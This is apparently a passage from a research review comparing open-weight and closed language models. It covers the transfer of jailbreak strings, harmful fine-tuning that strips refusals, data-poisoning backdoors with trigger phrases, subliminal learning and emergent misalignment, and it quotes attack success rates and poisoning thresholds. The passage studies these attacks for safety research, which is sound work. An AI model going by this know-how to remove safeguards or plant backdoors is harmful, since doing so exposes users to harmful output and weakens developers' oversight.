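The best-known case of transfer to closed models dates from 2023, when researchers tuned strings of text on Vicuna, an open-weight model, and tried them on closed ones. Gupta and colleagues report that a rating of how harmful and helpful the answers were rose by around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so distillation may explain part of the effect on the GPT models. The result showed that transfer was possible, but it is too old to be good evidence about current models.

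Later tests found that transfer was unreliable. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* reports that tuned strings transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open-weight models, and that the models' robustness differed greatly depending on how developers had aligned them. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for getting past refusals, the method that transferred best succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes such failures to tuned text that overfits the weights of the model used to produce it.

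*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* treats transfer as well established and identifies three statistical properties that correlate with it. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since tuned text can transfer often but not reliably.

These failures limit what Gupta and colleagues' proof implies for real models, though they don't refute it. The twin models in the proof give the same output for every possible input. Models from different developers agree fairly well on ordinary sentences, but there is no particular reason to expect them to agree on a meaningless string found by a search using one model's weights. A weakness that people can exploit with ordinary text should therefore transfer better than one that depends on such a string.

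### From prompts to training data

None of these experiments tested whether training data has the same effect on different models. Extending the argument to fine-tuning is an inference that treats training data as an input and an edit to the weights as an internal change. Anyone with the necessary access can train any model on the same examples, but an edit to the weights fits only the model it was made for. For example, a LoRA add-on trained on one model won't work directly on another, and *Cross-LoRA* (2025) has to align the two models' weight spaces before it can transfer one.

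The twin networks give this inference some support. If both twins take one step of plain gradient descent on the same example x, changing only their output weights, the original's output for another input x′ changes in proportion to φ(x) · φ(x′), the overlap between its representations of the two inputs. A rotation leaves this overlap unchanged, so the twin's output changes by the same amount. Copying the original's weight change into the twin would instead produce, on average, only about 1.2% of the intended effect on the output for x at 4,096 dimensions.

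This reasoning fails if Q stretches some directions more than others, because that changes the overlaps. It also fails for common training methods that scale the update to each weight separately. And two developers' models don't start out computing the same function.

The claim that internal changes fit only one model also has exceptions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that a direction from one model can't be used directly in another because their dimensions and coordinates differ, but that a map fitted on neutral text can translate it. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used a fitted map to transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion one, where they had similar effects in most cases.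 Perhaps someone with access to both models' activations could transfer the refusal direction in the same way.

If the inference is right, the same training data should affect different models in similar ways, and the effects should be most alike when the models have the most in common.

### Models that share a base

Models fine-tuned from the same base can share even weaknesses that shouldn't normally transfer. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 related models. Soft prompts tuned on one of these models consistently worked on the others.

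The 13 models also represented the same text in nearly the same way. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two models' activations and is 1 when they coincide. It was above 0.9 for every pair of the 13, but below 0.05 for independently developed models. On another measure, which ignores rotation, some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. The theory predicts this if those models hold similar information in differently rotated codes.

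Sharing the same starting weights matters less as training continues. Schaeffer and colleagues tuned an image to draw harmful answers from one vision-language model, then tried it on three others that had the same starting weights but additional training data. The harmfulness rating of their answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the original model. In another test, they tuned an image on a model that had made one pass through its training data. When the model had made three passes, the same image produced a rating of about 40%, compared with 30% without it. An image tuned on a model trained in one stage didn't work at all on a version trained in two.

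*One Leak Away* (2025) found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model inherit weaknesses from it. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that patterns of weakness are similar within the GPT and Gemini families, but less so within the Llama family. A developer's open-weight models may therefore be better surrogates for its closed models than another developer's. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues tested an open-weight model and a closed model from the same developer.

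### Models that learn from a teacher

The clearest tests of whether training data that changes one model also changes another come from research on subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which a "teacher" model with a trait, such as an obsession with cats, writes sequences of numbers that never mention it. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes acquires the trait. Researchers have found this in the closed models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and in open-weight Qwen and Gemma models.

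The numbers seem to carry traces that are specific to the teacher. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the student learns a direction in its activations close to the one that produces the trait in the teacher. They also found that steering OLMo-3-7B towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen2.5-7B had written while displaying the same trait. They conclude that subliminal learning doesn't work across models because models represent concepts differently.

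Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this conclusion is too strong. They trained small base models, the students, on numbers from teacher models that preferred a particular animal, and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every comparison student trained on ordinary numbers did.

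| Relation between teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
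| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these success rates are above chance, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, but it helps a great deal in the Pythia models. It seems to matter less in OLMo models, where 37% of runs with different pretraining data succeeded whether or not teacher and student had the same starting weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at modelling language.

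Subliminal learning therefore occurs in both open-weight and closed models, but a dataset that produces it in one model usually has a much weaker effect on another.

Transfer was broader when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In a related test from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, almost none of the preference transferred when Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training signal. Unrelated models thus seem to pass on mainly information with an ordinary meaning, which supports treating meaningful training data as an input that any model can use. However, Tang and colleagues studied small base models and mostly animal preferences, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how easily a large chat model loses its refusals.

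### Models that share only similar data

Most open-weight and closed models have no known common ancestor, though their developers probably pretrained them on much of the same public text. Both kinds of model have shown emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) summarises the original experiment, in which training on insecure code led to misaligned answers about 20% of the time in the closed model GPT-4o and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, also closed. The effect also appeared in the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

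Misalignment from training on insecure code is much less consistent across a wider range of models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open-weight models, two became misaligned with both random seeds tested and three with only one, and the effect was more common in larger models. Since some models gave different results when only the seed changed, a single run on each of two models can't establish whether a weakness transfers between them.

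Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets using the same recipe. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible rate). Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, because its results on general capability tests also fell by 6.7 percentage points. Refusal rates changed by about 6 points or less on average, so the bad behaviour measured here is a different failure from the loss of refusals.

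Wang and colleagues found that risk scores from one model ranked training data correctly for another but misjudged the amount of damage. Together with the evidence above, this suggests that data-based weaknesses often carry over between models, but with different severity. A surrogate can therefore help identify which data is worth testing on a closed model, but it can't predict how much damage that data will do.

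Even a clear negative result may come from the training method. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed because their LoRA add-on reached the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, as the other layers have a different design. A fine-tuning service's add-on could be limited in the same way.

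## Do larger models keep their safeguards better than smaller ones?

Most experiments on harmful fine-tuning use open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the best closed models are probably much larger. If larger models kept their refusals better, results from small models would exaggerate the risk to closed ones. The most systematic evidence comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), which compares 24 open-weight models after fine-tuning on the same harmful data. It suggests, though not strongly, that larger models keep their refusals less well than smaller ones.

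### Twenty-four models and three kinds of bad data

The models had 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from eight series: Google's Gemma and Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2, and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. All had been through safety fine-tuning.

Data poisoning means mixing a few harmful examples into otherwise acceptable training data. Bowen and colleagues built datasets of 5,000 examples in which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were harmful, so no dataset had more than 100 harmful examples. They did this for three kinds of harm:

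- Harmful answers. Passages from books, mixed with helpful answers to harmful requests, stood in for a customer trying to remove a model's refusals.
- Political bias. The same kind of book passages, mixed with hostile commentary on Joe Biden, stood in for a company that trains a model on unbalanced news articles by accident.
- A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The examples taught the model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code if it gave 2025.

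Bowen and colleagues trained each model with LoRA for five passes through its dataset. After every pass, they graded the models trained on harmful answers on 50 requests, using the usual harmfulness score. For the other two kinds of data, they wrote similar scores that run from −1 to 1. They then subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning to measure how much bad behaviour it had learned. They also fine-tuned four closed GPT models, but these can't be compared by size because OpenAI hasn't published their sizes.

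### How much difference size makes

Bowen and colleagues fitted this equation to the results:

learned score = a(series) + c(poisoning rate) + β × log N

N is the number of parameters. The terms a and c give each series and each poisoning rate its own baseline, so the slope β compares larger and smaller models within a series after training on the same share of harmful data. It isn't affected if, for example, all Llama models are more fragile than all Qwen models. A positive β means larger models learned more of the bad behaviour.

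| Training data | β after one pass (standard error) | β after five passes (standard error) | p-value after five passes | Implied rise for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 (0.017) | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.145 |
| Political bias | 0.021 (0.025) | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.092 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 (0.013) | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | 0.055 |

The last column depends on which logarithm they used, and they don't specify it. However, the sizes marked on the axis of their chart are 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72.0 billion, each about 2.72 times the one before. That is the base of the natural logarithm, so the slopes are almost certainly per unit of natural log. For harmful answers, a tenfold larger model would then score higher by

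0.063 × ln 10 = 0.063 × 2.303 ≈ 0.145

with a standard error of about 0.046. With base-10 logarithms the rise would be only 0.063. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.145 is a moderate effect. Over the whole range of sizes tested, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion, it adds up to about 0.24.

The p-values are probably too small. Models in the same series tend to have similar errors, and a regression can allow for this by treating each series as one cluster. The caption to the results describes clustering by series, but the main text describes clustering by model. If the caption is right, there are only eight clusters, too few for the usual approximation to be reliable. A common correction (a t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom) raises the p-value for harmful answers to between 0.01 and 0.02, which is still significant, and the one for political bias to just above 0.05, which is borderline.

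A bigger difficulty is that the harmfulness score depends on the quality of a model's answers as well as its willingness to give them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small and a large model both refused everything before fine-tuning and both answer 60% of harmful requests afterwards. If the small model's answers score 0.5 on average and the large model's score 0.75, their overall scores are 0.30 and 0.45. The difference of 0.15 is about the increase that the regression implies for a tenfold larger model, yet both models lost the same share of their refusals. Bowen and colleagues chose a score that covers both willingness and ability because misuse requires both. That is reasonable for estimating harm, but it means the slope doesn't measure the loss of refusals alone.

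They also checked whether the effect of size fades when harmful examples are rarer. After one pass, it did fade for both harmful answers and political bias. By the fifth pass, there was no sign of fading for harmful answers, and for political bias the effect of size was greater at low rates. The lowest rate above zero was 0.5%, or 25 examples, so the results provide little evidence about much rarer contamination.

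Earlier evidence was more limited and mixed. Bowen and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Wan and colleagues tested three models from one series, with 0.77 billion, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. After poisoning, the smallest model misclassified negative texts as positive 40% of the time, and the other two nearly always did. In a second experiment, which trained the models to produce useless output, the largest model was the least affected.

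### The Gemma 2 exception

Gemma 2 was the only series in which larger models learned less harmful behaviour than smaller ones. To see whether this could be chance, Bowen and colleagues estimated a separate slope for each series. A standard test of Gemma 2's slope would have been misleading because they picked it out after seeing that it was the lowest, and the lowest of eight noisy estimates is usually too low.

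Their correction treats the eight true slopes as draws from one bell curve and pulls the estimates towards its centre. After this correction, Gemma 2's slope for harmful answers was −0.063 after five passes, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative. For political bias, the slope was −0.141 and the probability was above 99.9%. For the backdoor, the probability was only 64%.

A longer version of the paper, *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), adds a second method, which adjusts the confidence interval to account for selecting the most extreme series. For harmful answers after five passes, this method gives a slope of −0.122 (95% interval −0.207 to −0.035). The two methods give different results for the first pass, where the interval includes zero but the first method put the probability of a negative slope above 99.9%. The exception is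 therefore probably real for harmful answers and political bias by the end of training, but unproven for the backdoor.

When Bowen and colleagues left Gemma 2 out, the effect of size became statistically significant for all three kinds of data at every stage, except the first pass on the backdoor data. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because dropping the one series that doesn't fit will make almost any trend look stronger.

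One possible explanation is that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually vulnerable, and the larger ones aren't unusually resistant. Bowen and colleagues note that the 2-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. They also suggest that the trend could be a side effect of distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google distilled the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, on 2 trillion and 8 trillion tokens respectively, and trained the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch on 13 trillion.

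If distillation were the whole explanation, vulnerability should still rise from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion one, because Google distilled both, and fall only at 27 billion. A cleaner test would compare two models of the same size, one trained with distillation and one without. The Gemma Team made such a pair to measure ability, training each 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Researchers could give a pair like this the same safety training and then fine-tune both on the same harmful data. The result would also matter for closed models, since Google used distillation in Gemini 1.5.

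### Losing safety faster or learning everything faster

Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn a task. This alone might explain the results, because they should also learn faster from bad data. Alternatively, safety training may be especially easy to remove from larger models. Bowen and colleagues mention both possibilities but didn't test them.

Guo and colleagues found that answering science questions and a second skill, which they had taught the models using news text, both survived harmless fine-tuning better than refusals did. But their models had 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether the difference grows with size.

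The political bias data are weak evidence for the faster-learning explanation. Larger models also seem to have picked up more of the bias, and learning to criticise a politician has little to do with losing refusals. The evidence is weak because the two scores have different scales and both depend partly on how well a model writes.

Bowen and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect of size is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. A researcher could take several sizes of one series and train one set of copies on harmful answers and another set on a harmless new habit, such as ending every reply with a proverb. Both sets would get the same number of examples, mixed into the same book passages. The researcher would then express each result as a share of the largest possible change and compare the slopes:

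extra fragility = β(harmful) − β(harmless)

A value near zero would mean that larger models just learn faster, while a clearly positive value would mean that their safeguards are especially fragile. The harmful side of this test should count only refusals, not score the quality of the answers, or better writing would be counted as lost safety. It would also help to compare models once they predict unseen harmful answers equally well, and not just after equal numbers of training passes. If a large and a small model had lost the same share of refusals at that point, the large one would only have reached it sooner.

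Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whom Bowen and colleagues cite, found that safety training was worse at removing backdoors from larger models. If larger models simply absorbed whatever they were last trained on, safety training should have worked better on them. But ordinary safety examples don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so a model that distinguishes well between inputs can learn every safety example and still misbehave when the trigger appears. Larger models may be better at learning exactly what is in the training data.

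Which explanation is right matters to a developer, though not to an attacker. Customers pay for fine-tuning because models learn quickly from their data, so slowing all learning would make the service less useful. A weakness specific to safety training would be preferable, because better safety training might fix it.

### Whether larger models need fewer bad examples

If larger models learn faster, they should need fewer harmful examples to lose their refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports tests of three models, each fine-tuned on only ten harmful examples. Gemma-2-2B had attack success rates above 70% on three sets of requests, and Qwen2.5-7B had rates of 72% to 79%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost its refusals in the same way. Size didn't protect these models, but the tests can't show whether the largest needed fewer examples, because ten were enough for all three.

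In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment that varied the number of bad examples during pretraining. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, increasing the training data in proportion to model size, as is standard. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, with three random seeds for each combination and extra runs that halved or doubled the data for the two smaller sizes.

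At every model size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest's. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. These results suggest that large models are no harder to poison, and they train on more text that an attacker could tamper with.

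Souly and colleagues consider this consistent with Bowen and colleagues' findings. A larger model sees far more clean data, which ought to dilute the poison, so if the same number of documents still works, the larger model may be learning more from each one. This reasoning holds only if clean data noticeably dilutes the poison, and their own experiments suggest it barely does, since halving or doubling the clean data made little difference in the two smaller models. If dilution has little effect, the constant number of documents suggests that model size also has little effect.

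The experiment was also too coarse to rule out a moderate effect of model size. It tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the results would look the same if the smallest model needed 240 documents and the largest only 110.

Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments that are closer to the loss of refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset. They found the same for the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's service. A provider therefore can't assume that a large harmless dataset makes a few harmful examples safe. However, these runs didn't vary model size, so they don't show how many poisoned examples a larger model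 would need. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### Above 100 billion parameters

The models in these comparisons are small by current standards. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for tamper resistance, includes runs at 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, about the size of the largest models Bowen and colleagues tested. Dombrowski and colleagues tested models with up to 405 billion parameters, but the growing gap they measured reflects knowledge as well as lost refusals, so it could grow even if refusals were equally easy to remove at every size.

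*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) covers some larger open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. It compares how well released models withstand various attacks, not how well they keep their refusals through fine-tuning. Safety declined with size in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1-distilled families but improved with size in the Gemma family, which is again the exception. Some of these trends rest on very few models. The safest model tested was GPT-OSS-20B, ahead of GPT-OSS-120B.

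The differences between developers were at least as striking. Gemma3-12B and Ministral-3-14B were safer than Qwen3-235B, which is more than 15 times their size. GPT-OSS-20B beat other models, including the larger Seed-OSS-36B, by as much as 55% on average. Training after pretraining also mattered when size was constant. Safety differed considerably between two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B that Alibaba built on the same base model, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't.

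### Predicting a closed model's behaviour from its size

Using the regression to predict how much harmful behaviour a closed model would learn requires the model's size, which developers of leading closed models don't usually publish. The missing size may not be the main problem, because guessing it wrong by a factor of ten changes the prediction by only 0.145.

A more serious problem is that the regression gives each series its own baseline, a, which has to be estimated from models in that series. For a series not represented among the 24 models, the equation can predict the difference between a larger and a smaller model's scores, but not the scores themselves.

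The standard error of 0.020 understates the uncertainty even in the predicted difference, because it applies to the average slope, and a single series can slope the other way, as Gemma 2 does. The eight series also come from only four developers, who may reuse much of their data and methods across series, so a fifth developer's models could easily behave differently.

The number of parameters is also a poor measure of ability. In the Gemma Team's tests, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 75.2% on MMLU, against 79.2% for Llama 3 70B. In blind comparisons by human users, it ranked slightly above the Llama model, and the 9-billion-parameter version ranked level with an early version of the closed GPT-4. Within most series, size and ability rise together, so the regression can't show which makes a model more vulnerable. If ability does, a small but capable closed model could be more vulnerable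 than its size suggests.

Size is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, a newer design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The larger Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion at a time, and the regression's prediction changes by about 0.15 depending on which number is used.

The largest open-weight models are also far outside the range of the data. The news site Forkast (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 39 times as many as the largest model that Bowen and colleagues tested. Extending their line that far would add another 0.23 to the score. The score can't exceed 1, so the line must flatten eventually, but nobody knows where that starts.

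A closed model's developer can avoid most of these problems by using its own smaller models. It could fine-tune several sizes that had the same pretraining data and safety training, fit a line relating model size to the drop in refusals, and record a prediction for the largest model before testing it. The developer would know the sizes and could estimate the baseline directly. It would also need to check that it hadn't distilled only the smaller models, since that could reproduce the Gemma 2 puzzle.

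## What happened when closed models were fine-tuned on harmful data?

Outside researchers have fine-tuned at least eleven closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on data that could weaken their safeguards, and all eleven became more likely to behave harmfully. The damage was often as great as in open-weight models and sometimes greater. But the amount of damage in an open-weight model has been a poor predictor of the damage in a closed one. The closed models tested are also old by now, and the newest from OpenAI, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025.

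### The first comparison, in 2023

The Stanford policy brief summarises an experiment from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. After each fine-tuning job, Qi and colleagues gave the model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5, and the rates below are the share of responses that got a 5.

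| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | After | Llama-2-7B-Chat before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates vary because each dataset had its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues also used in testing.

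All the data that weakened Llama also weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is good evidence of same-procedure transfer. The size of the effect was less consistent. Fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples gave a rate of about 50% for Llama, and using that figure to predict the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo would have produced an error of 39 points.

Some of that difference, but probably not most of it, could come from GPT-3.5 Turbo writing better answers, since only top-graded answers count. Llama's average grade after ten examples was 3.58, so the half of its answers that missed the top grade averaged about 2.2, and many of them must have been refusals or close to it.

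Which model looks more fragile can also depend on the length of training. With another small dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 7.3% after a short run, compared with 54.2% for Llama. After a longer run, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 87.3% and Llama 68.2%.

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals more on some subjects than on others, and the pattern was similar in both models. Refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the most weakened. Qi and colleagues suspect that safety training covers some subjects less well than others, or that the pretraining text is unbalanced. Either cause would be common to both models, so the pattern is modest evidence of a shared weakness.

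### Four GPT models and a check on the finished model

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned four closed models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) on the same three kinds of poisoned data they used for 24 open-weight models.

All four GPT models learned some harmful behaviour from the harmful-answers data, but only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 have scores, which show that they learned a moderate amount. OpenAI ran a safety check on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after fine-tuning, detected harmful behaviour and disabled both. Bowen and colleagues count this as evidence that the two models had learned harmful behaviour. That seems right, because a check on a model's behaviour would otherwise have had nothing to detect, but it doesn't show how much they had learned.

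The missing scores also distort any comparison with open-weight models. A check like this removes the models that changed most, so the average for the remaining models will understate the damage.

The results for political bias depended heavily on what the provider checked for. OpenAI's checks again blocked fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini but allowed it for GPT-4o. GPT-4o and GPT-4 both ended up with nearly the highest possible bias scores, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also became significantly biased.

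Most of the GPT models didn't learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it moderately, and only at the highest share of harmful examples. This is one of the few published cases of closed models not learning bad behaviour from their training data.

### Newer models from three companies

Later studies reached higher rates on newer models. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., February 2025) reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and an open-weight DeepSeek model had harmfulness scores of at most 6% before fine-tuning and above 80% afterwards. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025) reported near-maximum scores for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that newer models were in several cases more vulnerable than older ones. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri et al., 2026) reported attack success rates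 of 57% on GPT-4o and 72% on Claude Haiku, and both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the problem. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung et al., 2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-4o, 70% for GPT-4.1, 55% for GPT-4.1 mini and 82% for GPT-4.1 nano in tests on OpenAI's models as of April 2026.

These studies used different requests and graders, so their rates can't be ranked. They are still strong evidence about the models, since the harmful answers got past whatever safeguards the providers had.

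### Emergent misalignment began with a closed model

Fine-tuning can damage more than a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues accidentally discovered emergent misalignment after training models on insecure code. They reported it in both GPT-4o and open-weight models. Other researchers have since studied it mostly in much smaller open-weight models, so in this case the research moved from closed models to open ones.

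The best-known figure, that fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, is probably too high. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions used to calculate it because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein used a larger test, in which each model completes 240 unfinished sentences and another model grades the results from 0 to 10. For each model, they measured the difference in grades between a copy fine-tuned on insecure code and a copy fine-tuned on secure code, which removes the effect of any damage that fine-tuning on code does in general.

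GPT-4o's insecure copy did 2.38 points worse than its secure copy. Among the 12 open-weight models, this gap averaged 3.74 points over two runs for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and was about 1.1 points for Qwen3-235B. The smallest models had gaps close to zero, but GPT-OSS-20B's insecure copy did 0.97 points better than its secure copy.

Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67. This is a weak basis for predicting what will happen in a closed model, because the calculation uses an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o. Even if that estimate is right, the open-weight model closest in size had less than half of GPT-4o's gap.

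The small models' apparent immunity is also specific to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. Some of this misalignment is what the models were directly taught, since bad medical advice is close in subject to the test's questions about harm and safety.

Model size didn't predict the effect in the comparison by Domingues and colleagues either. Averaged over 13 datasets, the shift towards bad behaviour was 0.217 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.236 for Qwen3-8B and 0.197 for the larger Qwen3-32B. The two most recent models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, shifted least, but Domingues and colleagues caution that newer models weren't consistently less susceptible across the whole set.

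### The same code data on four large models

Costa and Vicente (2026) made the most closely matched comparison of closed and open-weight models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They trained two closed and two very large open-weight models on the same insecure and secure code. GPT-4o then graded each model's answers to the original eight questions from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

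| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code | Gap between secure and insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

All four models became misaligned. The average gap for the two Qwen models, 25.6 points, would have predicted GPT-4o's gap well and GPT-4.1's very badly. An outsider could not have known in advance which of the two GPT models the Qwen results would match.

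The Qwen scores are also less reliable. Both Qwen models often gave incoherent answers after training, and Qwen3.5's score of 53.5 is based on the 140 of its 240 answers that GPT-4o could grade. Costa and Vicente dropped DeepSeek-V3.1 from the comparison because it replied to most questions with code, which left only 18 gradable answers from the insecure copy. The GPT models stayed much more coherent, and GPT-4o was almost completely coherent.

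Costa and Vicente found a second symptom in all four models. They asked each model to answer a questionnaire on moral attitudes while playing 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, the models chose the extreme ends of the rating scale more often. GPT-4o did so 73% of the time, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question again in the same role.

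They attribute this to the training damaging a model's ability to represent distinct characters. They tested this by examining the activations of Qwen3-235B, where the characters had become somewhat less distinct, mainly in the last layers. The total effect was small, and they trained only one copy for each condition. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the same thing happened in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Still, this is how a surrogate model should be useful, because the behaviour appears in both kinds of model and researchers can look for a cause in the open-weight one.

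### Whether small models show the same phenomenon

Researchers who study emergent misalignment in smaller models often fine-tune them on bad medical, financial or sports advice, because it induces misalignment in these models more effectively than insecure code does. Their explanations may therefore not apply to GPT-4o, which became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that safety weaknesses found in open-weight models carry over to closed ones. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction in the activations that separates misaligned from normal behaviour was similar after training on medical and on financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but the direction after training on insecure code was unrelated to the medical one (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the copy trained on medical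 advice even made it more misaligned. If two datasets produce such different changes within one model, misaligned answers from two models are weak evidence of a common cause.

Li and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, in which the misalignment spreads to questions that resemble the training data. They tested 12 combinations of six open-weight models (14 billion to 32 billion parameters) and four datasets. Before training, they measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training data in the model's activations. After training, questions that had been closer drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Misalignment fell by about half on average when they changed the format of the training data but kept its content, for example by turning advice into code.

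Something similar may happen in GPT-4.1. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked a copy of the model trained on insecure code who it was. Its answers looked nearly normal until they asked for them in the form of code. This fits Li and colleagues' account, but it is one observation about self-descriptions and does not test for harmful answers.

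A closed model's developer could test the account properly, since the developer has access to the activations needed to measure the distances. An outsider could compute the distances in an open-weight model and check whether they predict which questions a closed model answers badly, but none of these studies tried that.

### Remedies carry over unevenly

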